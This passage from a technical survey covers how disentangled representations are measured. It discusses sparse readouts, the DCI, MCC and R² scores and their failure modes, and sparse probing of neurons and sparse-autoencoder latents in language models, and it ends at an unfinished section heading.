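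The squared penalty does badly here because it doesn't depend on which directions the units follow. A learning algorithm is rotation invariant if rotating all its inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Such an algorithm performs equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it can do no better than a learner that isn't told which rotation was applied. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) uses this to prove a lower bound on error for inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) shows that an idealized form of gradient descent on a single-layer logistic classifier, started from zero weights, is rotation invariant. A plain probe trained this way therefore can't exploit a disentangled code even when it is given one.

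Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulation. They drew 100 normally distributed concepts, with strong correlations between nearby concepts (0.9 for adjacent ones), and made the label a weighted sum of some of them plus a little noise. The disentangled code was the concepts themselves, and the entangled code was a random rotation of them. They fitted Lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) and Ridge (linear regression with a squared penalty) on each code. They used between 25 and 150 training examples, chose the penalty strength by cross-validation, and averaged the results over ten runs.

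When 5% of the concepts were relevant, Lasso on the disentangled code explained more than half of the variance in the test labels after 25 examples. The other three combinations of regression method and code explained almost none. Lasso reached its best performance after 50 examples on the disentangled code and after 150 on the entangled one. Ridge performed identically on both codes, since a rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights. The advantage of disentanglement shrank as the share of relevant concepts rose towards 80%, and with enough examples all four combinations performed similarly.

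So the benefit depends on a sparse readout, a label with few relevant concepts, and a shortage of examples. Having few predictors also makes a network easier to understand, however much data there is, because a person can inspect three units but not three thousand.

### Many predictors without any mixing

A readout can also need many units even when no unit mixes concepts. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for each of ten equally common dog breeds, and each latent is active on every picture of its breed and on nothing else. A readout for "dog" has to add up all ten latents to find every dog. With k latents it finds k/10 of the dogs, so a single latent finds 10%.

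This resembles the k/m rule for the even rotation, but the errors are different. A unit in the rotated code responds to fifteen other concepts, so its value is a noisy estimate of any one of them. A breed latent is active only for dogs, but it misses the other nine breeds. These misses barely lower accuracy when the concept is rare. If 1% of pictures show dogs, a readout that uses one breed latent is 99.1% accurate even though it misses nine dogs in ten.

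As with the weekdays, whether the code counts as disentangled depends on which concepts are listed. It is perfectly disentangled for breeds but spreads "dog" over ten units. The readout needs ten predictors either way, so we can't conclude from a high count alone that units mix concepts.

### From sparse readouts to a disentangled code

Lachapelle and colleagues also prove a converse. In their Theorem 3.1, many prediction tasks share one encoder, but each task has its own readout and depends on only some of the concepts. The training objective is to predict every task as well as possible without any readout using more units than its task has relevant concepts. Under certain assumptions, any encoder that achieves this is disentangled. The labels help because concepts cannot be recovered from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

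The theorem assumes unlimited data, infinitely many tasks and as many units as concepts. It also assumes that the labels reveal the quantity Wz behind them, and that both the concept values and the task weights vary in enough independent directions. These latter assumptions guarantee only that the representation is a linear mixture of the concepts. Two further assumptions ensure that the representation separates the concepts.

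- Among tasks with the same relevant concepts, the weights must vary enough that exact cancellations have probability zero.
- For every concept, the tasks that don't use it must between them use all the others.

The proof is a counting argument. If a unit helps to read a concept, any task that uses that concept must also use the unit, because cancellations have been ruled out. Since L is invertible, each concept can be paired with a different unit that helps to read it. A task with five relevant concepts then needs at least the five units paired with them, and its limit is five, so it can use no others. Some task uses sentiment but not tense. If the unit paired with tense also helped to read sentiment, that task would need it in addition to the units paired with its own concepts, and would exceed its limit. So no unit can help to read more than one concept, and the code is disentangled.

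A counterexample from the same paper shows why the weights have to vary. There are three concepts and three tasks, with labels z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. Suppose the concepts relate to the units as follows:

z₁ = 3u₁ − u₂ − u₃
z₂ = −u₁ + u₂ + 3u₃
z₃ = u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃

Every concept needs all three units, but the task labels are 2u₁ + 2u₃, 4u₁ + 2u₂ and 4u₂ + 4u₃. Each label needs only two units, the same number as in a disentangled code, so a sparsity limit on these tasks would not detect the entanglement. Adding a task with the label 2z₁ + z₂ would detect it, because that label equals 5u₁ − u₂ + u₃ and needs three units.

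The other assumption fails if, say, tense and sentiment are always relevant to the same tasks. It is easier to satisfy with more tasks. If each of six concepts is relevant to a task with probability ½, independently of the others, the paper's bound on the chance of failure is below 10% after 20 tasks and below 0.002% after 50. In real tasks, which concepts are relevant is unlikely to be this independent. Unlike many earlier results, the theorem does not require the concepts themselves to be independent.

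### Tests on images

An exact limit on the number of predictors is impractical to optimize, so Lachapelle and colleagues replaced it with a Lasso penalty. They tested the method on 3D Shapes, a set of synthetic images that vary in six factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Each task had 50 images and a label that was a random weighted sum of about half the factors. They scored the result by pairing each factor with a different unit and averaging the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

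With uncorrelated factors, the Lasso version scored 0.99, compared with 0.63 for training without a penalty. When the correlation setting was 0.9, Lasso scored 0.96 and Ridge 0.79. These figures are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true factors. They could not have identified it from prediction accuracy on new examples, because linearly equivalent codes predict equally well.

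The method tolerated some violations of the theory. It still worked well when every factor had a nonzero weight but many weights were small. It also worked reasonably well when factors were relevant only in fixed pairs. When all six factors were relevant to every task, it did worse than Ridge.

Sparse readouts were also tested on miniImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in which a classifier must learn five new classes from five examples each. The representation had about 16,000 units. Accuracy held up at around 30% sparsity and then declined gradually. The readouts could therefore do without some of the units, but this doesn't show that the units were disentangled, because the photographs have no list of true factors to compare them with.

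The theorem assumes equal numbers of units and concepts, which is a serious limitation for dictionaries because they have more units than concepts. If a code contains two copies of tense, two tasks can each read a different copy, and both readouts stay sparse. To discourage such duplicates, Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, added a second penalty that encourages tasks to reuse the same units. They prove that in an idealized setting with independent factors, using few units per task and avoiding duplicates is enough to recover each factor up to an invertible function of that factor alone.

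In one experiment, a network had six units for three factors of dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes. DCI, a disentanglement score with a maximum of 100, rewards one-to-one matches between units and factors. The network scored 27.8 without penalties, 71.9 with the sparsity penalty alone and 98.8 with both the sparsity and sharing penalties. With the sparsity penalty alone, each task used the right factors, but some factors were split or duplicated across units. Too strong a sharing penalty crowded the tasks onto too few units.

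Other results from Fumero and colleagues also show that accuracy is a poor measure of disentanglement. On 3D Shapes, the two penalties raised DCI from 44.4 to 87.7, while accuracy went from 96.2% to 95.8%. The penalties helped more when the test data differed from the training data. On Waterbirds, where the background of a bird photograph can mislead a classifier, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 88.4% with one labelled example per class. They could not measure disentanglement on real photographs, so it is less certain why accuracy improved there.

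### Whether trained networks hold linear mixtures

Everything derived from L⁻¹ depends on the premise that the representation is a linear mixture of the true concepts. Lachapelle and colleagues support this premise by citing *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020), which proves a somewhat different result. That paper considers models that score each possible label y by taking the dot product of a representation of the input, f(x), and a vector for the label, g(y), and then convert the scores into probabilities. Language models such as GPT-2 use their last layer to score possible next tokens in this way.

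In such a model, the log of the ratio of label A's probability to label B's is (g(A) − g(B)) · f(x). If two models assign the same probabilities, this product is the same in both models for every pair of labels. With enough sufficiently different pairs, solving these equations shows that one model's f(x) is an invertible matrix times the other's. This requires at least M + 1 classes for a classifier whose representation has M dimensions.

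The theorem relates two trained models to each other but not to the true concepts, as Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. Two models could agree perfectly while both represented the concepts nonlinearly. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) use "statistical identifiability" for agreement between training runs and "structural identifiability" for agreement with the factors behind the data. Lachapelle and colleagues assume structural identifiability.

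Reizinger and colleagues prove that a classifier that reaches the best possible loss represents the concepts up to a linear map, under specific assumptions about how the data arise. Each class must have a centre on a sphere, the concept values of its examples must scatter around that centre in a particular bell-shaped distribution, and no two sets of concept values may produce the same input. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers with enough capacity, but only for the part of the concepts that affects the training labels. For language models, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) also offers a guarantee up to linear mixtures, and describes recovering individual concepts as substantially harder.

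Most of these results cover only the last layer before the output, while interpretability researchers often study earlier ones. Nelson and colleagues show that earlier layers also agree between training runs, up to a rotation, reflection or shift and some remaining error. The bound on this error depends on how much the later layers stretch or compress distances, which is difficult to measure. They remove the rotation with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are statistically independent. This disentangled several synthetic datasets well. However, ICA relies on independence, and it did much worse in Lachapelle and colleagues' experiments when the factors were strongly correlated.

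A successful linear probe shows that, in a particular network, the concept is approximately a weighted sum of the units. This is only half of the premise, which also requires every unit to be a weighted sum of the concepts. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) draws on theory which predicts that, with enough dimensions, random untrained features support linear decoding just as well as trained ones do. Such features can be highly nonlinear functions of the concepts.

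The number of units may also differ from the number of concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that research on disentanglement usually assumes no more concepts than dimensions, whereas dictionary learning assumes more. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) base their case for dictionaries on Reizinger and colleagues' theorem, but acknowledge that it requires equal numbers of units and concepts. If a network stores more independently varying concepts than it has dimensions, L has no inverse and no linear readout can recover all of them exactly. Klindt and colleagues appeal to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering long lists of numbers from short ones, which shows that nonlinear methods can still recover the concepts if few are active at once.

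When there are more units than concepts, a concept can have many exact readouts. If the units are z₁, z₁ and z₂, the weights (1, 0, 0) and (½, ½, 0) both recover z₁. Ridge regression penalizes the second set less because its squared weights have a smaller sum, so it uses two predictors where one would do. Counting the nonzero weights of an ordinary probe can therefore greatly overstate how many latents of a dictionary a concept needs. The relevant number is the size of the smallest set of latents that predicts the concept well enough, and finding that set requires a search.

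## Scores for disentanglement and the conditions under which they mislead

Researchers usually score disentanglement without searching for the smallest sufficient set of units. Some fit one readout per concept and measure how evenly its weights spread over the units, while others correlate each unit with each concept. Both methods need data labeled with the true concepts, and both can give an entangled representation a high score.

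### The importance matrix

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes five scores: disentanglement (D), completeness (C), informativeness (I), explicitness (E) and size (S). D and C come from an importance matrix R, which has a row for each of the L units and a column for each of the K concepts. One trains a readout to predict each concept from all the units, and the entry Rᵢⱼ is unit i's share in predicting concept j. For a linear readout on units scaled to equal variance, this share is the absolute weight on unit i divided by the sum of the absolute weights for that concept. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is unit i's share of the improvement from the trees' splits. Each column sums to 1, so every concept counts equally, however hard it is to predict.

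Disentanglement describes the rows. Dividing row i by its total gives proportions Pᵢⱼ, and the unit's score is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The sum is the negative of the row's entropy, which measures how evenly the unit's importance is spread over the concepts. Logarithms to base K keep the entropy between 0 and 1. With four concepts, a unit that is equally important for two of them has P = (½, ½, 0, 0). Its entropy is log₄ 2 = ½, so it scores 1 − ½ = 0.5. A unit that matters for only one concept scores 1, and a unit that matters equally for all four scores 0. The score also depends on how many concepts the researcher lists. With 100 concepts, the unit that matters equally for two would score 0.85.

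The overall D is an average over units, weighted by each unit's row total divided by K, so units that no readout uses do not affect D.

Completeness describes the columns:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

The logarithm's base is now L, the number of units, and the overall C is the plain average over concepts. C is the score closest to a count of predictors. A concept spread evenly over k of L units scores 1 − log k / log L, which is about 0.76 for 10 of 16,384 latents. A concept spread evenly over ten units scores only 0.23 in a code with 20 units, and 0 in a code with ten. With 16,384 latents, C falls to 0.5 only when the concept is spread over 128 of them. Converting C back into an effective number of predictors, L^(1−C), helps when comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

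D is easy to misread because R describes the readouts, so D measures how many concepts a unit helps to predict, which can differ from how many concepts influence it. In the code (z₁, z₁ + z₂), with independent concepts of equal variance, predicting z₁ requires only the first unit, while predicting z₂ requires both. The first unit depends only on z₁, but it scores 0.13 because both readouts use it. The second unit mixes the two concepts and still scores a perfect 1, since only the readout for z₂ uses it.

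### How much information, and how easy to use

Informativeness is 1 minus the prediction error of a readout powerful enough to extract everything the code holds about a concept. Explicitness measures how much of that power is necessary. One trains readouts of increasing capacity, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plots their error on test data. Let A be the area between this curve and the lowest error that the code ever reaches. Then

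E = 1 − A / T

where T is the area of the triangle that a steady fall from the error of a trivial guess to the best possible error would enclose. For example, suppose readouts of capacity 1, 2 and 3 have errors of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and guessing has an error of 1. Then A is 0.2, T is 1 and E is 0.8. E is 1 when the simplest readout already does as well as any other.

Explicitness is therefore meaningless without informativeness. On a code of pure noise, a more powerful readout does no better than a simple one, so E is 1 even though the code contains no information about the concepts. Size is K/L, the number of concepts per unit. Eastwood and colleagues report it because larger codes tend to score higher on informativeness and explicitness. On one dataset, autoencoders with 5 units had I = 0.75 and E = 0.74, compared with 1.0 and 0.93 for autoencoders with 500.

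We can combine several of these scores to identify which kind of match a code achieves. Suppose there are as many units as concepts and the simplest readout is linear. If I and E are both 1, the code is an invertible linear mixture of the concepts. If D and C are also 1, each unit is one concept, up to order, sign and scale. The sum-and-difference layout has I = E = 1 but D = C = 0.

Eastwood and colleagues computed the scores for several codes of MPI3D-Real, a dataset of about a million photographs of a robotic arm with seven labelled factors. One code was an even linear mixture of the labels themselves. Its D and C should in theory be 0. With a neural network as the readout, they were 0.13 and 0.22, while I and E were both 1.0. With a random forest, E dropped to 0.72, because each split in a decision tree uses only one unit, which makes it hard for the trees to combine several units.

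The choice of readout affected D even more for raw pixels, which scored 0.22 with a neural network, 0.37 with a method based on random features and 0.84 with a random forest. A score of 0.84 would suggest that individual pixels are highly disentangled, which would be odd, so a published D is hard to interpret without knowing the readout.

A high D is also weak evidence of how well an ordinary readout will perform. Across 30 codes and 14 prediction tasks, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear readouts, while D and C correlated much more weakly. This is expected because invertible linear mixing doesn't change how well an unrestricted linear readout can perform.

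### Correlations and explained variance

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) needs no trained readout. It is the average absolute correlation over matched pairs of units and concepts, but papers match them in two ways. Joshi and colleagues match units and concepts one to one, choosing the matching with the highest total correlation, as Lachapelle and colleagues did for their images. Mueller and colleagues take the best unit for each concept, so one unit can be matched to several concepts. Suppose the concepts are z₁ and z₂, one unit is z₁ + z₂ and the other is noise. The mixed unit has a correlation of 0.71 with each concept, so the best-unit version gives 0.71. The one-to-one version has to match one concept to the noise unit and gives about 0.35.

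Either version can use ordinary (Pearson) correlation or rank (Spearman) correlation. Rank correlation gives a perfect score to any unit that always rises, or always falls, with its concept, even if the relationship is curved.

R² is the share of a concept's variance that a regression on all the units explains, averaged over concepts. Like any unrestricted linear readout, it can't distinguish a disentangled code from a linearly entangled one, so some papers use MCC and R² to test different things. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC to test whether individual concepts are recovered and R² to test whether subspaces are recovered.

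The table shows the scores for some small codes, assuming independent concepts with equal variance, exact linear readouts and the one-to-one MCC. In the last row, the readout for z₁ weights its two copies equally.

| Code | MCC | R² | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (z₁, z₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sixteen concepts spread evenly over sixteen units | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
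| (z₁, z₁ + z₂) | 0.85 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| (z₁, z₁, z₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |

An MCC of 0.71 may look respectable, but for two concepts it can mean complete mixing.

### Comparing activation distributions

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, score each unit by how differently it behaves across the classes of a dataset, such as the four news topics in AG News. They first used a coarser measure, the overlap between the 80 most active units for each class. For parts of speech, all four classes shared about 38% of these units in the language model Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 18% in a dictionary of 16,000 latents. They objected that this measure treats a unit as equally entangled whether its activations for different classes are similar or hardly overlap.

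Their separability score uses the whole distribution. For one unit and k classes, let fᵢ be the distribution of its activations on class i and M the average of the k distributions. The score is

√( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

where H is entropy in bits. The quantity in square brackets, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the number of bits that one activation reveals about the class when all classes are equally common. Dividing by log₂ k and taking the square root gives a number between 0 and 1. The score for a layer is the average over its units.

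With four classes, a unit that has a separate range of values for each class scores 1. A unit that separates sports from the other three topics, but not those three from each other, provides 0.81 bits of information about the class and scores 0.64. Under this formula, a perfect detector of one topic would score lower than a unit that tracks all four. To correct this, a special rule gives a score of 1 to latents that are active on only one class.

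The score therefore measures something different from disentanglement. If the classes were the four combinations of tense and sentiment, the unit 2z₁ + z₂ would score 1 even though it mixes the two concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this kind of result, arguing that a unit active for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activations for them are clearly distinct. The score also cannot show whether, say, topic is separate from sentiment, because the classes in each of their datasets are alternatives to one another.

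Sparse autoencoders scored higher than the original neurons on all five datasets. On AG News, the score was 0.37 for Gemma-2-2B's neurons, 0.65 for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one with 65,000. Among autoencoders of the same width, sparser ones scored higher. Higher scores were also associated with more selective removal of a class from the model's predictions.

Some of the advantage could come from latents firing rarely. A latent that fires on a single text scores 1 under the special rule, whatever it represents, and a few activations can look well separated by chance. The largest dictionary has an L0 of 93, so an average latent fires on about one input in 700. If each text contributes one activation vector, that is about 23 of the 16,000 texts in the emotions dataset, or about four for each of its six emotions. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show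 how much of the advantage remains.

### Tests on codes with known answers

A surprising score for a trained network may be due to a problem with the network or with the score. Joshi and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by not training any encoders. They sampled the true concepts and computed the units from them with a formula they chose, so they knew in advance whether the code was disentangled. Most of their experiments used five concepts and 1,000 samples, with results averaged over five runs.

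The constructed codes included rescaled copies of the concepts, curved functions of single concepts, and linear mixtures. Others left concepts out, had more units than concepts, or were pure noise. The researchers also varied whether the concepts were independent, correlated, or related by exact laws such as V = IR. They asked for four properties, listed below with their verdicts. D is the disentanglement score from DCI.

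| Desired property | MCC | R² | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between concepts don't change the score | Fails | Holds | Partly holds |
| The score drops when the code loses a concept, but not when it omits a redundant one | Fails | Partly holds | Partly holds |
| Extra units don't change the score | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Noise scores about zero | Fails | Holds | Partly holds |

These failures matter most for MCC because it is the most widely used score. The researchers examined 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear independent component analysis and causal representation learning, which tries to recover the causal variables behind data. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

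### Correlated concepts

Suppose the units are z₁ + ½z₂ and ½z₁ + z₂. If the concepts are independent, each unit has a correlation of 0.89 with its main concept. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, this rises to 0.99. The code has not changed, but a unit that partly follows z₂ now follows z₁ almost as well, because the two concepts nearly coincide. For a mixing strength ε (here ½) and a correlation ρ between the concepts, Joshi and colleagues derive

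MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

for this pair. The expression approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1. In their simulations, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled codes.

The limit stated for linearly entangled codes in general has exceptions. In the sum-and-difference layout, the correlation of the difference z₁ − z₂ with each concept approaches zero as the correlation ρ between the concepts approaches 1. At ρ = 0.9, the sum has an absolute correlation of 0.97 with each concept, and the difference only 0.22. The one-to-one MCC is then 0.60, lower than the 0.71 for independent concepts. The best-unit version uses the sum for both concepts and gives 0.97. The direction of the error can therefore depend on the version of MCC as well as on the data.

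D has the opposite weakness. For the units z₁ + ½z₂ and ½z₁ + z₂, each exact readout gives two-thirds of its weight to one unit and a third to the other, so D is 0.08 whatever the correlation between the concepts. Joshi and colleagues found that D fell to nearly zero under even moderate mixing, which made a moderately mixed code hard to distinguish from one that had recovered nothing.

They recommend R² for correlated concepts, although it can't show whether each concept has its own unit. Another remedy is to compute the score on test data in which the concepts are uncorrelated. Mueller and colleagues trained autoencoders on text with correlated concepts, but computed MCC on 1,007 sentences without those correlations.

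### Missing concepts

In another experiment, the code kept some of ten independent concepts perfectly and dropped the rest. The one-to-one MCC was 1 even when only one concept was left, because it averages only over matched pairs and the nine missing concepts have no match. R² fell in proportion to the number of concepts lost, down to 0.1.

Joshi and colleagues report conflicting results for D. They prove that it stays perfect when concepts go missing, and their summary lists a perfect score with nine of ten concepts lost, but they describe the curve from the detailed experiment as declining steadily. The normalization of R can explain the difference. Their proof weights each concept by its total importance, so a concept that the code can't predict barely affects D. Eastwood and colleagues instead make every column of R sum to 1, so the importances for a missing concept still add up to 1,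 even if its readout is only fitting noise.

If only one unit is left, it receives all the importance for all ten concepts, so D is 0 instead of 1. If the importance for missing concepts spreads evenly over the remaining units, D is 0.86 with nine concepts kept and 0.35 with five. Two papers could thus report DCI scores of 1 and 0 for the same code.

A code can omit a concept without losing information. For example, if z₂ is the cube of z₁, a code that keeps z₁ still determines z₂. R² and D correctly stayed near 1 in this case because a nonlinear readout can predict z₂ from the unit for z₁. But when the omitted concept depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, none of the scores correctly indicated that the code had lost no information.

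### More units than concepts

Dictionaries have many more units than labelled concepts, and Joshi and colleagues found no score that was reliable for every code of this kind. When each concept was stored as its sine and cosine, MCC was about 0.85, because neither unit matches the concept alone. When they spread each concept over ten units, MCC fell to about 0.65, although the code still determined every concept. D stayed near 1. R² was reliable for these codes but collapsed for one that combined curved copies of single concepts with nonlinear mixtures. The scores all stayed unchanged only when the units were plain rescaled copies of the concepts.

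D failed on linear mixtures. Its score for an entangled code of five concepts rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per concept to about 0.80 with ten. The researchers call this a false positive, but part of the increase may reflect a real change in the code. Among 50 units pointing in random directions in a five-dimensional space, the one closest to a given concept typically has a correlation of 0.90 with it, compared with 0.69 among five. A large set of random mixtures of a few concepts therefore includes some nearly pure units by chance, and a readout can give these more weight.

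Chance matches between random directions and concepts get weaker as the number of concepts grows. With 16,384 random directions and 2,000 independent concepts, the direction closest to a given concept has a correlation of only about 0.1 with it. The rise from 0.42 to 0.80 is therefore a reason to be cautious about benchmarks with few concepts, but a dictionary trained on a large language model may not show a similar rise.

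### Pure noise and the number of samples

The last test used units unrelated to the concepts. R² stayed near zero, and D was moderately inflated when samples were few. MCC reached 0.83 with as many units as concepts and twice as many samples as units.

MCC is vulnerable because it selects the best matches. Over n samples, the correlation between a noise unit and a concept is typically about 1/√n in size. The largest of m such correlations is roughly

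√(2 ln m / n)

where m is the number of units. Joshi and colleagues use this as an approximate noise floor for MCC and conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever m/n is above 0.1. They add that researchers studying language models routinely exceed this, for example with 4,096 units and a few hundred samples.

The formula doesn't support such a general rule. It depends on the number of units only through a logarithm, so the number of samples matters far more than the ratio:

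| Units (m) | Samples (n) | m/n | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |
| 65,536 | 10,000 | 6.6 | 0.05 |

With 4,096 units and 500 samples, the ratio of units to samples (m/n) is 82 times the threshold of 0.1. The floor is still lower than with ten units and 100 samples, where m/n is exactly 0.1. Keeping m/n at 0.1 with 4,096 units would take about 41,000 samples, but about 1,700 are enough to lower the floor to 0.1.

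The rule seems to come from experiments with very small codes. Joshi and colleagues list floors of 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68 for m/n ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. These are the values for ten units with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples, so m/n rose only because the number of samples fell. The threshold is a reasonable guide for codes of about ten units, but none of the experiments used more than 200 units, so they don't support applying it to codes with thousands.

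The figure of 0.83 also needs caution, because the formula gives only 0.48 for the same ratio. The researchers attribute the gap to approximations that work poorly for few units and few samples, but this doesn't seem to explain all of it. If the setting had ten units and 20 samples, as the listed floor implies, the best of ten chance correlations would average about 0.42, and a one-to-one matching can't do better than that. Noise scores of around 0.85 are typical when there are only four samples. The researchers may have computed MCC on just four of the 20 samples, since they reserve a fifth of the data for testing when a score needs a trained readout, but they don't describe doing so.

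For sparse latents, however, the formula can underestimate the noise floor. It assumes that chance correlations follow a bell curve, which fails when both the latent and the concept are rare. Suppose five of 500 samples contain a concept, and a latent fires on exactly one sample. If that sample is one of the five, the correlation is 0.45. Each such latent has a 1% chance of this, so a dictionary with several hundred of them will probably contain a few, which puts the real noise floor for that concept far above 0.18.

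Selecting latents on one set of data and scoring them on another avoids most of this problem. Mueller and colleagues chose the best latent for each concept on their training sentences and computed its correlation on the test sentences. A latent that matched a concept by luck in training has no advantage on new sentences, so noise should score about zero on average.

### What a sound report contains

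No single score is enough, because none measures both whether the code contains the concepts and how closely individual units match them. R² or informativeness measures the first, and D, C or MCC measures the second. To interpret D and C, a reader also needs to know the type of readout, the normalization of R and the numbers of units and concepts, and for MCC, whether the matching was one to one. If the concepts are correlated in the test data, the evaluation should report those correlations or use a balanced test set. For a dictionary, Joshi and colleagues advise comparing the scores with those of a code that has as many units as concepts.

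They also advise computing every score on a noise code with the same numbers of units, concepts and samples. For sparse latents, it is better to keep the real activations and shuffle the labels, since this preserves how rarely each latent fires. Comparison with an untrained autoencoder, which Mueller and colleagues included as a baseline, instead shows what training added, because the untrained latents are random combinations of real activations and already carry information about the concepts.

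Reports should give the number of samples and the number of positive examples of each rare concept alongside the score. If two reports each use 4,096 latents and 500 samples, but a concept appears in 250 samples in the first and only five in the second, the same MCC would be much weaker evidence in the second.

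## How many units it takes to read one concept

Completeness describes how evenly a readout spreads its weights, but it doesn't give the smallest number of units that would be enough to read the concept. A k-sparse probe estimates that number more directly. The researcher selects k units, fits a linear readout on those units alone and scores it on new examples. Repeating this with larger values of k gives a curve of accuracy against k, and the concept needs roughly the number of units at which the curve levels off.

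In practice, the curve often keeps rising, but more slowly, as the probe reads more units. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran such probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks on a dictionary of 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 76.3% with one latent and 80.0% with five. New random seeds moved these figures by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so the gain is real, but the averages don't show whether every task gained a little or a few tasks gained a lot. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a similar rise on the same number of tasks, from 76.5% to 81.0%. On simpler text, probes levelled off at about ten latents for most of the dictionaries that Mueller and colleagues trained. One can turn such a curve into a count by taking the smallest number of units at which accuracy is within, say, one point of that of a probe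 on all the units.

### Choosing the units

A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 10¹⁹ sets of five, too many to try. Researchers usually score each unit separately and keep the top k. The score can be the difference in the unit's mean activation between positive and negative examples, the information the unit gives about the label, or the unit's weight in a larger probe with an L1 penalty.

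*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced sparse probing of language models and added two methods for choosing k units. The first starts with a large set of units, then repeatedly discards those with the smallest weights and refits until k are left. The second finds the provably best set of k units, but is feasible only for small k. Both methods first filter the units by mean difference, so the second method's set is guaranteed to be the best only among units that pass the filter.

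Ranking units individually can overstate how many are needed to read a concept. Suppose tense (z₁) and sentiment (z₂) are independent and each is +1 or −1. The first two units both equal z₁ + z₂, and the third equals z₂. The third unit has the same average for past and present sentences, so ranking units by how much their averages differ between tenses puts it last. The top two units together identify the tense 75% of the time, no better than either one alone. Subtracting the third unit from either of them gives the tense exactly, so two units are enough, but someone adding units in ranked order would need all three.

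Correlated units also make the selection unstable. If two latents fire on nearly the same inputs, small differences between training samples decide which one ranks higher, so two runs can select different latents and reach the same accuracy. Once a probe uses one of them, the other adds almost nothing, so a good search leaves it out. A list of selected units can therefore omit others that carry the concept. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected units and probing again to find the rest.

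### From neurons to dictionaries

Gurnee and colleagues probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 concepts. They found single neurons that fired almost only on French text, on Go code or on US patent documents. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. So a single neuron can be enough to read a concept even when the model barely depends on that neuron.

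Compound words gave a different result. Three neurons in one early layer responded to "social security" but mostly did not respond to either word in other phrases. Each also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". The sum of their activations still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed, because each neuron fired on different unrelated phrases.

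Probes needed fewer neurons per concept in larger models on average, especially for programming languages and facts about people. The number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model can also split one neuron's role among several more specific neurons, which works against the trend. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model.

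Since then, researchers have moved from probing neurons to probing dictionaries, and have begun to test the probing method itself. Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, trained 35 dictionaries on them, and checked whether the dictionaries with higher probe accuracy also had directions that better matched the true ones. The table shows the rank correlations.

| What the label describes | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
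|---|---|---|---|
| One true direction | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of two or three true directions | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The most informative k, the number of latents used to predict a label, depends on whether the label matches one direction or several. Nobody knows this in advance for a real model. For labels that matched one direction, nearly every dictionary passed 99% accuracy at k = 16, even though the dictionaries' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Near-perfect accuracy from sixteen latents is weak evidence of a one-to-one match.

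A low count can also be misleading, because finding one latent with moderate accuracy doesn't show that training discovered the concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with some parts frozen at random values or held close to them. The best single latent had an accuracy of 0.69 in these dictionaries and 0.72 in fully trained ones, where guessing gives 0.50. They attribute this to the number of latents, since some of the tens of thousands will match a concept by chance. Part of the accuracy also comes from information in the real activations, as with untrained autoencoders.

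### Sparse probes against ordinary ones

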